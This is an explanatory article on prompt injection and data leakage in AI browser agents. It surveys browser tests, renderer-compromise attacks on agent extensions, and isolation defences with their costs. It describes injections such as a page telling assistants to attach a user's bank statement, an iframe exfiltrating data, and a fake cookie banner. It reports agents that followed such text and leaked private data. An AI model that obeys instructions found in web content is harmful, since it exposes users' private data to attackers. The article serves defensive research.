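The news site's process and Gmail's process never read each other's memory. The text reaches the email because the user asked for it. People have always been able to do the same by copying and pasting, which the same-origin policy does not restrict.

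The danger comes from step 3, where the model receives the user's request and the article together as text. The model may wrongly treat text in the article as an instruction, and such text is called a prompt injection. For example, the article might contain a sentence telling AI assistants to add the user's latest bank statement to any email they write. If the model follows this instruction, the agent may open the statement and send it.

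Keeping sites in separate memory does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never has to read any memory. The agent reads the attacker's instruction on a page and then sends out the stolen data by acting on a page. The browser can't block either ability, because the agent needs both to write the email.

An attack can also begin long after the agent has read the private data. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents keep a history of requests, pages and replies to complete multi-step tasks. Payment details from a shop may still be in that history when the agent opens an attacker's page.

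### Seven browsers with different boundaries

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how much seven browsers let their agents read and do. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results in April.

Researchers built web pages about a person called Alice. One page stated that Alice likes cats and contained an iframe from a different domain stating that she likes horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the iframe, which a script on the surrounding page could not have done.

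| Agent | Reads iframes from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
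| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Firefox gave its agent the least access. When the user clicked a button to summarize a page, Firefox sent the model the text of the outer page, with no sign that the page contained an iframe. Claude for Chrome had the most power because Anthropic built it as an extension with access to every site. It could run its own JavaScript in a page or in an iframe from another origin. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

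Roesner and Kohlbrenner used a test page to get the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to copy text from another origin's iframe into a form, which sent it to the page's owner. They also demonstrated the reverse attack, in which the iframe steals from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying for ordinary browsing because pages with private content often include advertisements from other companies. The first attack has fewer targets, since many sensitive sites block other sites from embedding them in iframes or do not receive the user's login cookies there.

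Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the same combination of abilities, but the researchers did not find an injection that worked on them. When the researchers asked all four agents to follow any instructions on a test page, Atlas complied and the other three refused. They used only simple injections, so the refusals do not show how these agents would respond to a skilled attacker.

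An attacker can steal data from another site through one of these four agents by writing text that the model follows as instructions, without exploiting a browser bug. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Training a model to resist attacks can make it refuse them more often, but a browser enforcing a process boundary can refuse every request that breaks a rule. If a model resisted 99 percent of attempts, an attacker whose page reached 10,000 agents would still succeed about 100 times.

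The conclusion applies more strongly to some of the seven browsers than to others. An injection in a page that Firefox's agent summarizes can distort the summary, but the agent gets no other site's data from that page that it could leak, and it cannot type into another site.

Some agents also mixed up sites without any injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed animals it had read about on pages from different domains. In the same way, a false telephone number on a fake bank page could turn up later when the user asks for the bank's number.

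The researchers reported their findings to the companies more than 60 days before publication. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent responses the researchers considered thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Mozilla did not respond, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. OpenAI's objection is fair regarding the likelihood of a real attack, but the agent had access to other origins regardless of how good the injection was.

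### When an attacker controls a renderer

With site isolation, an attacker who has taken over a renderer process normally needs a second bug to reach other sites. Lee and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) studied whether an AI agent would remove that need.

They examined two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions that add an agent to Chrome. The most popular of the seven extensions, Sider, had 6 million users. To get a compromised renderer, they ran the products on an older version of Chromium with known bugs.

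In all nine products, the attacker could read information the agent's software had stored, such as the user's email address, past conversations or the key that gives access to the AI service. In eight, the attacker could also give the agent instructions as if they came from the user. WebPilot was the exception because it could do little more than summarize pages. In demonstrations, the researchers obtained the abstract of an unpublished paper from a test submission site and sent a phishing email from a victim's account.

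Lee and colleagues traced the attacks to two mistakes. The part of the software that runs the agent did not check where the user's supposed instructions came from, and the software gave the processes that run web pages too much access to stored data. Developers made both mistakes because they trusted any message that seemed to come from their own code, even though some of that code shares a process with web pages.

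Chrome's site locks already deal with this problem for websites. The browser process also attaches the correct origin to messages for the agent's software, which only had to check it. The researchers' first three recommendations follow from this:

- Accept instructions only from the panel where the user types them.
- Keep stored data away from processes that run web pages.
- Give those processes only the information they strictly need.

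Their fourth recommendation, to keep the agent to what the user asked, is harder to follow because it must address prompt injection as well as forged messages. The researchers kept web content away from the part of the agent that plans a task. They also had a second model compare each proposed action with the plan and the user's request.

| Agent | Injections that succeeded, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
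|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89% and 0% | 20% and 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52% and 0% | 27% and 29% |

In BrowserOS, withholding web content from the planner stopped 85 of 100 injections, and the second model stopped the other 15. But a planner without access to page content may plan badly. For example, when a user asked for a trending post on a forum, the planner couldn't determine which posts were trending.

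The zeros are limited evidence of safety because each injection only tried to make the agent open one web address. The researchers also designed the injections to get past the products' existing defences, not the new one. An attacker who knew about the second model could try to mislead it too.

BrowserOS fixed the faults that Lee and colleagues had reported, then replaced the part of its design that handles instructions. The researchers found that a similar attack worked on the new version and no longer needed a bug in the renderer. They were still waiting for the other developers when they wrote their paper.

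### Later tests and fixes

By June 2026, Wang and colleagues had produced better evidence on OpenAI's objection. They had an agent complete a task involving private information on one page, then an unrelated task on a second page where an attacker had placed an injection. They used imitation websites and counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact targeted information on the second page.

They tested Atlas and Comet by hand, with 150 runs for each AI model. Their results for Atlas add up to 99 leaks, or 66 percent. Comet leaked in 92 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injection a few months earlier, and these leaks show that the two researchers were right to be cautious about its refusals.

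Without an injection, the agents did not carry data from the first page to the second. But even with no attacker involved, BrowserOS included private information from an embedded iframe every time it was asked to summarize a whole page in a text box. The agent had arguably done what the user asked.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX also tricked Atlas, Comet and other AI browsers into bypassing their safeguards and revealing login details. According to 文少 (2026), in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, while Perplexity closed LayerX's report without acting on it. Anthropic released a fix for Claude for Chrome, but LayerX found that it did not solve the problem.

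OpenAI announced in July that it would close the Atlas browser on 9 August and move its agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). Some of the features would go to a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). The results for Atlas may not hold for these replacements, because they could give the agent different access.

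OpenAI had meanwhile added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT that prevents data theft by turning off live browsing and the agent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). In November, OpenAI had to repair the mode after researchers bypassed it, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

### Faults that developers can repair

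Some of these weaknesses are programming mistakes, while others come from the work that people want agents to do.

| Weakness | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| The agent accepts instructions from a web page's process | Check which process sent them |
| Web pages' processes can read the agent's stored data | Restrict access to the agent's own processes |
| The agent reads iframes and tabs that a task does not need | Withhold them |
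| The model treats text on a page as an instruction | Training makes this rarer but does not rule it out |
| Text from one site influences what the agent does on another | None, if the user's task depends on it |

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Google has taken a step in this direction with Agent Origin Sets, which limit the origins that Chrome's agent can use for a task. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a stricter version for BrowserOS that stopped every leak in their tests. It records the origin of everything the agent reads and asks the user before the agent writes any of it to another origin.

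Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that the same-origin policy is the wrong rule for agents. They built 28 imitation websites and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required the agent to move data between origins. In one, the agent had to check a discount on a speaker by looking up the usual price on a shopping search engine, which meant taking the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs of this harmless task.

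SOPGuard also missed data theft within a single origin. In another test, a private message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile belonged to the same origin, so SOPGuard did not block the copying, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls the model's output once the model has read the malicious text, so the result does not measure how often a model would follow such instructions.

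A model that never mistook a page's text for an instruction could still be misled by false information. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest of several laptops, and one seller lists a false price. The agent has to use the listed prices to choose. Zverev and colleagues tested six attacks of this general kind on agents with no added defence, this time using the models' own responses. The attacks succeeded in 40 percent of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 80 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

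## Is the cost of isolating a browser agent compute or lost function?

Isolating a browser agent uses more compute, stops the agent from doing some tasks at all, and takes up the user's attention. It adds model calls, delay and sometimes a sandbox, which is a separate environment for the agent to run in. Tasks that require confirmation can succeed only if the user is there to approve them, and the approval protects the user only if they notice when something is wrong.

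If a browser can't tell whether an action is safe, developers can have it use more compute to run another check, give up function by refusing the action, or interrupt the user to ask.

### A rule that pages already obeyed

Site isolation made Chrome use 9 to 13 percent more memory, but web pages lost little functionality because isolation mostly enforced the same-origin policy, which they already worked under.

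Browser agents never had to obey such a rule, and people often use them to carry information between sites. In January 2026 Google launched auto browse, which lets its Gemini model click and type in Chrome. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of the agent opening several airline and hotel sites to compare prices for a family trip. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes an agent for recruiters that reads profiles on networking sites and creates candidate files in the company's own system. The recruiters' agent could not do this job if the browser kept each site's content away from every other site.

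The argument applies less to tasks on a single site. Most of the ordinary tasks in the benchmark by Zverev and colleagues stay within one origin, but the researchers chose that mix, and it may not match what people ask agents to do. Comparing prices is also easier to protect than filling in candidate files, because the agent can report the result to the user without writing one site's data into another.

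An agent that works across sites is easier to isolate when the user's request shows which sites it needs. The browser can allow those sites and block the rest, which mainly takes extra compute. Isolation is harder when the agent learns from a page what to do next, because the browser can't easily tell a useful instruction from an attacker's.

### How Chrome limits an agent to relevant sites

Google announced Agent Origin Sets in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control would amount to a way around site isolation. The full design works as follows:

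1. The planning model, which reads web pages and chooses the agent's actions, proposes the origins it wants to use for a task.
2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant. It does not see web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly.
3. Chrome keeps two sets of approved origins. The agent may only read from origins in the read-only set, but it may also click and type on those in the read-writable set.
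4. Chrome withholds content from all other origins. If a page contains an advertisement in an iframe from an unrelated origin, the model does not see the advertisement.
5. If the planning model wants to open a new origin, another model checks that the origin is relevant. Chrome also restricts addresses that the planning model has written itself to known, public ones, because an address such as `attacker.example/?card=4471` could carry stolen data.
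6. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. After a veto, the planning model tries again, and after repeated vetoes it can hand the task back to the user.
7. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to stop for approval before it pays for something or sends a message.

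The gating function and the critic are shielded from web pages but still receive proposals from the planning model. If that model has followed an injected instruction, it can propose a harmful origin or action, and the other two have to detect that the proposal doesn't fit the task.

Hiding iframes also misses some third-party content, because many websites run scripts from other companies that can write text directly into the page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, examined 1,270 real pages and found that the browser attributed 58.7 percent of third-party elements to the website itself. Chrome's check would treat those elements as the site's own.

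Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker wrote that the company could not find the right balance without seeing how the limits affected people's tasks, and promised to adjust them to reduce "unnecessary friction". The simpler version may explain why Chrome's agent could read an iframe from another origin when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it early in 2026. But they asked the agent about the page's contents, so the full version might also have treated the iframe as relevant and let the agent read it.

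In an undated version of Chromium's source code (2025), checks on moves between origins and prompts for sensitive sites are on by default, but confirmation of new origins is off. A comment in the code describes an optional "dark launch" mode, in which Chrome queries a server about whether to allow a new origin but only records the answer. Google can change such defaults for some users during a trial, so the code does not show what Chrome does today.

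In August 2026, Berschadski described the critic, the restriction to relevant origins and the user confirmations as parts of Chrome's design, but did not mention a separate read-only set. Google does not appear to have published figures on how often these protections delay, interrupt or prevent a task.

### Ingredients on one site, a cart on another

Parker's example of a task that has to cross sites is collecting ingredients on one and filling a shopping cart on another. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the ingredients for a lasagne on `recipes.example` and order them from `shop.example`. The recipe lists 12 ingredients, one of which is a spice mix sold only at `spices.example`. Under the full design, the task would go roughly like this:

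| Step | Extra compute | Approval or possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Allow reading on the recipe site, and reading and writing at the shop | Relevance checks | Unlikely to fail, since the user named both sites |
| Read the recipe | Scan of the page for injections | None |
| Sign in to the shop | Check by the critic | The user approves use of the saved password |
| Find 11 ingredients and add them to the cart | Check by the critic for every action | The critic may veto a reasonable substitute |
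| Pay the shop | Check by the critic | The user approves the payment or completes it |
| Open the spice shop | Relevance check | Fails if the check refuses the new origin |

Filling the cart uses most of the compute. If each ingredient takes three actions, the critic must make 33 checks. Engineers can reduce this overhead with a faster critic, as Chrome's engineers reduced the overhead of starting processes.

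Approving the password and the payment takes little time, and many users would want to be asked anyway. If Chrome also asked about each of the 33 smaller actions, the agent would save the user little work.

The spice shop is a harder case because only the recipe page names it. A browser that allowed only the sites in the user's request would refuse to open it, and the user would have to step in or go without the spice mix. Chrome's relevance check could allow it, since buying spices fits the request. But an attacker could register a domain such as `lasagne-spices.example` and recommend it in a comment below the recipe. A stricter check blocks more attackers but also more real shops, and a faster computer does not help it tell them apart.

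In the full design, the recipe site is in the read-only set, so the agent can't type there, and a malicious comment can't get the agent to post the user's home address as a reply. The simpler version has no read-only set. If Chrome puts the recipe site in the read-writable set instead, only the critic and the confirmations can stop that post.

### Planning without seeing the page

Google's critic borrows partly from CaMeL, a stricter design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. One model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a complete plan as a program. A second model reads outside content and returns values to the program, but can't change the plan. Ordinary software runs the program and restricts where data may go.

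For the lasagne, the plan might be to extract the list of ingredients, search the shop for each one and add the first result. An injection in the recipe could change an ingredient, but it could not add a step that opens the user's email. The design works poorly when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions on a page, because the planning model would have to write the steps before the agent has read the page.

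CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-like tasks in which agents use fixed commands, such as sending an email or reading a calendar. Plans can be short because each command has a clear meaning. Foerster and colleagues counted an average of about 5 commands per plan on AgentDojo.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used the same benchmark to compare two rules for restricting an agent that ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best. The first rule comes from FIDES, a related design that tracks information. This rule forbids the agent from taking any important action after untrusted content has entered the model's context, and restricts where confidential data can go. The second rule tracks where the data came from.

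| Protection on AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's built-in defence alone | 83.7% |
| Built-in defence and the data-source rule | 62.5% |
| Built-in defence and the FIDES rule | 33.2% |

Replacing the broad rule with the data-source rule recovered 29 of the 50 percentage points lost under the broad rule. The remaining 21 points are lost function, at least for this agent.

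Websites and desktop programs are harder to plan for than the tasks in AgentDojo. An agent may encounter a cookie banner, a logged-out session or a button that has moved. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that work from the screen and tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks. The plans grew to about 41 commands and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan covered situations that did not arise.

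Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically checked tasks without isolation. With isolation, the agent solved 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 within five. The published result that the design keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance is based on allowing five attempts and using the benchmark's checker to identify a successful one. A user has no such checker, and a failed attempt on a live website may already have placed an order.

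Models process text in small pieces called tokens, which providers charge for. Each attempt used 1.88 times as many tokens as the agent without isolation, so five attempts would use about nine times as many. Extra compute recovered some function in this experiment, but nearly half of the 109 tasks still failed.

Better engineering helped more than repeated attempts. The researchers instructed the planning model to have the second model describe the screen and confirm a guess before each action. This raised the number of tasks solved within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60.

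They also adapted FIDES, which calls its planning model again at every step. It solved 40 of the 60 tasks within five attempts, compared with 39 for CaMeL, but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an agent without isolation. Two designs can therefore lose almost the same amount of function while one uses about 16 times as much compute as the other.

Even the strict separation did not prevent every attack. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing such banners. The attack misled the agent about where to apply an existing step, without adding a new one.

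### Hiding only part of the page

Later designs let the planning model see more. Zverev and colleagues built SPIDES, which hides individual pieces of a page. The user lists the websites they trust, and the operators of those sites label the untrusted or private parts of a page. On a product page for earphones, for instance, the agent sees the product and its price, but a placeholder replaces the customer review.

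In SPIDES, the agent can use an isolated model to process the review without reading the text itself, which takes extra compute. If the agent decides it has to read the review, it can reveal the text, but it then needs the user's approval for any click on a trusted site, which requires their attention.

The table gives the share of the 56 ordinary tasks that agents completed, calculated from the researchers' results for two groups of tasks. Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) is an earlier defence whose isolated model can return only simple values, such as a number or a choice from a list.

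| Model | No defence | SPIDES | UCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% |

With the first three models, SPIDES lost between 5 and 11 percentage points, far less than UCM. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without it because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the text.

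SPIDES roughly doubled the compute cost of an average task. Depending on the model, a task cost between $0.37 and $1.42 with SPIDES and between $0.17 and $0.66 with no defence. Each completed task also involved an average of 1.84 approval requests. The researchers approved every request on the ordinary tasks, and the agent would have completed fewer of those tasks without the approvals.

They also assumed that users would recognize and refuse every request caused by an attack. Real users are likely to make mistakes, especially if most requests they see are harmless.

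SPIDES also creates work for website operators, who have to label their pages. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. Iqbal doubts that labels would be complete, because scripts from other companies change pages after they load and the operator may not know what those scripts add. The slow adoption of the headers for SharedArrayBuffer supports Iqbal's caution, although a label on a review section is easier to add than a header that removes a site's advertisements.

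SOPGuard, from Wang and colleagues, appears to hinder agents much less. It made tasks take 2 to 6 percent longer, and the researchers found no statistically significant change in the share of tasks completed. Their comparison had only five runs for each model and benchmark, so it could have missed a small drop. The completion rate also doesn't measure how often the agent stops to ask for approval. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, SOPGuard averaged 0.22 approvals per completed task, fewer than SPIDES, but it also let through attacks that SPIDES stopped.

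The number of interruptions depends on how precisely a defence tracks information. Suppose an agent reads a bank page and later replies to a comment on a forum, using only what it read on the forum. A cautious defence would interrupt the user because the reply might contain bank data. SOPGuard instead prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier pages contributed to the text. With GPT-5.4 and o3, the answers scored at least 0.955 for agreement with human judgements, where 1 is a perfect match. This method interrupts the user less often, but it relies on the model's judgement, and isolation was meant to reduce that reliance.

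Iqbal's design, INTACT, works on ordinary websites without labels from their operators. It gives the planning model one element of a page at a time, such as a link or a text box, and lets the model act only on that element. A malicious comment therefore can't make the agent click a button elsewhere. Iqbal compared INTACT's plans for 1,091 tasks on real pages with those of a planner that was given the whole page.

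| Median for each task | Whole page | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 55 |
| Cost | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |
| Planning time | 2.5 seconds | 83.2 seconds |

The extra quarter of a cent hardly matters, but few people would wait 83 seconds for a plan. Most of the delay comes from making the calls one after another. Iqbal estimates that running many of them in parallel would reduce the time to 12.5 seconds, but has not built this version.

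On 40 of the 1,091 tasks, or 3.7 percent, an AI judge found that only the whole-page plan selected suitable elements. The judge could not reach a verdict on many plans, and those 40 tasks are 6.5 percent of the 611 for which it reached a verdict on both plans. INTACT would need no approval for 979 tasks if it required approval only for third-party elements.

These results provide little evidence about tasks that cross sites. Each plan covered a single page, and nobody carried out the plans. INTACT also can't compare values in different elements, so it can't choose the cheapest of several hotels. Its low loss of function is probably due to the tasks as well as the design.

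Some protections barely slow an agent down. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) tested a check that, before the agent acts, confirms the page has not changed since the model looked at it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to a step in which the model typically reasoned for 5 to 15 seconds. Like site isolation, it enforces a rule that ordinary tasks rarely need to break.

### How much friction can better rules remove?

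Google expects to reduce friction by adjusting its gating functions as it learns from people's tasks, and several experiments support this. In the speaker-price task, SOPGuard interrupted the user every time, while SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of the 25 runs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found on AgentDojo that tracking information reduced the need for approvals without changing the share of tasks completed. The baseline agent asked before every important action, which left plenty of room for improvement.

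Roesner and Kohlbrenner are less optimistic about the products they tested. They argue that showing an agent only limited information about a page "severely limits the utility of browser agents", while letting it use the browser as a person does undermines decades of security work. Their comparison of seven browsers supports the general pattern, since the agents that could do the most also had the most access for an attacker to exploit. They did not measure how many tasks each agent could complete, so the comparison can't show how severe the loss of utility is.

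SPIDES suggests that developers can find a better compromise between these extremes, with about twice the compute and some approvals. But it relies on website operators to provide labels, and the researchers tested it on imitation sites they had labelled themselves. Until real sites provide such labels, Roesner and Kohlbrenner's dilemma remains close to the one browser makers face.

Better rules also have a limit. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a better arrangement of agents and their tools recovered some of the function lost to information-flow controls, but the researchers concluded that system design alone can't recover all of it. They see a need for safe ways to release restricted information when a task requires it.

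Precise tracking can show that a forum reply contains no bank data, so the browser has no reason to interrupt the user. It can also show that the spice shop's address came from the recipe page, but not whether the user wants to buy there. The browser still has to refuse, ask the user or rely on a model's guess.

Google is in the best position to measure how often people's tasks reach that point. The "dark launch" mode in Chrome's code would let the company count how many new origins its check would refuse without yet blocking any.
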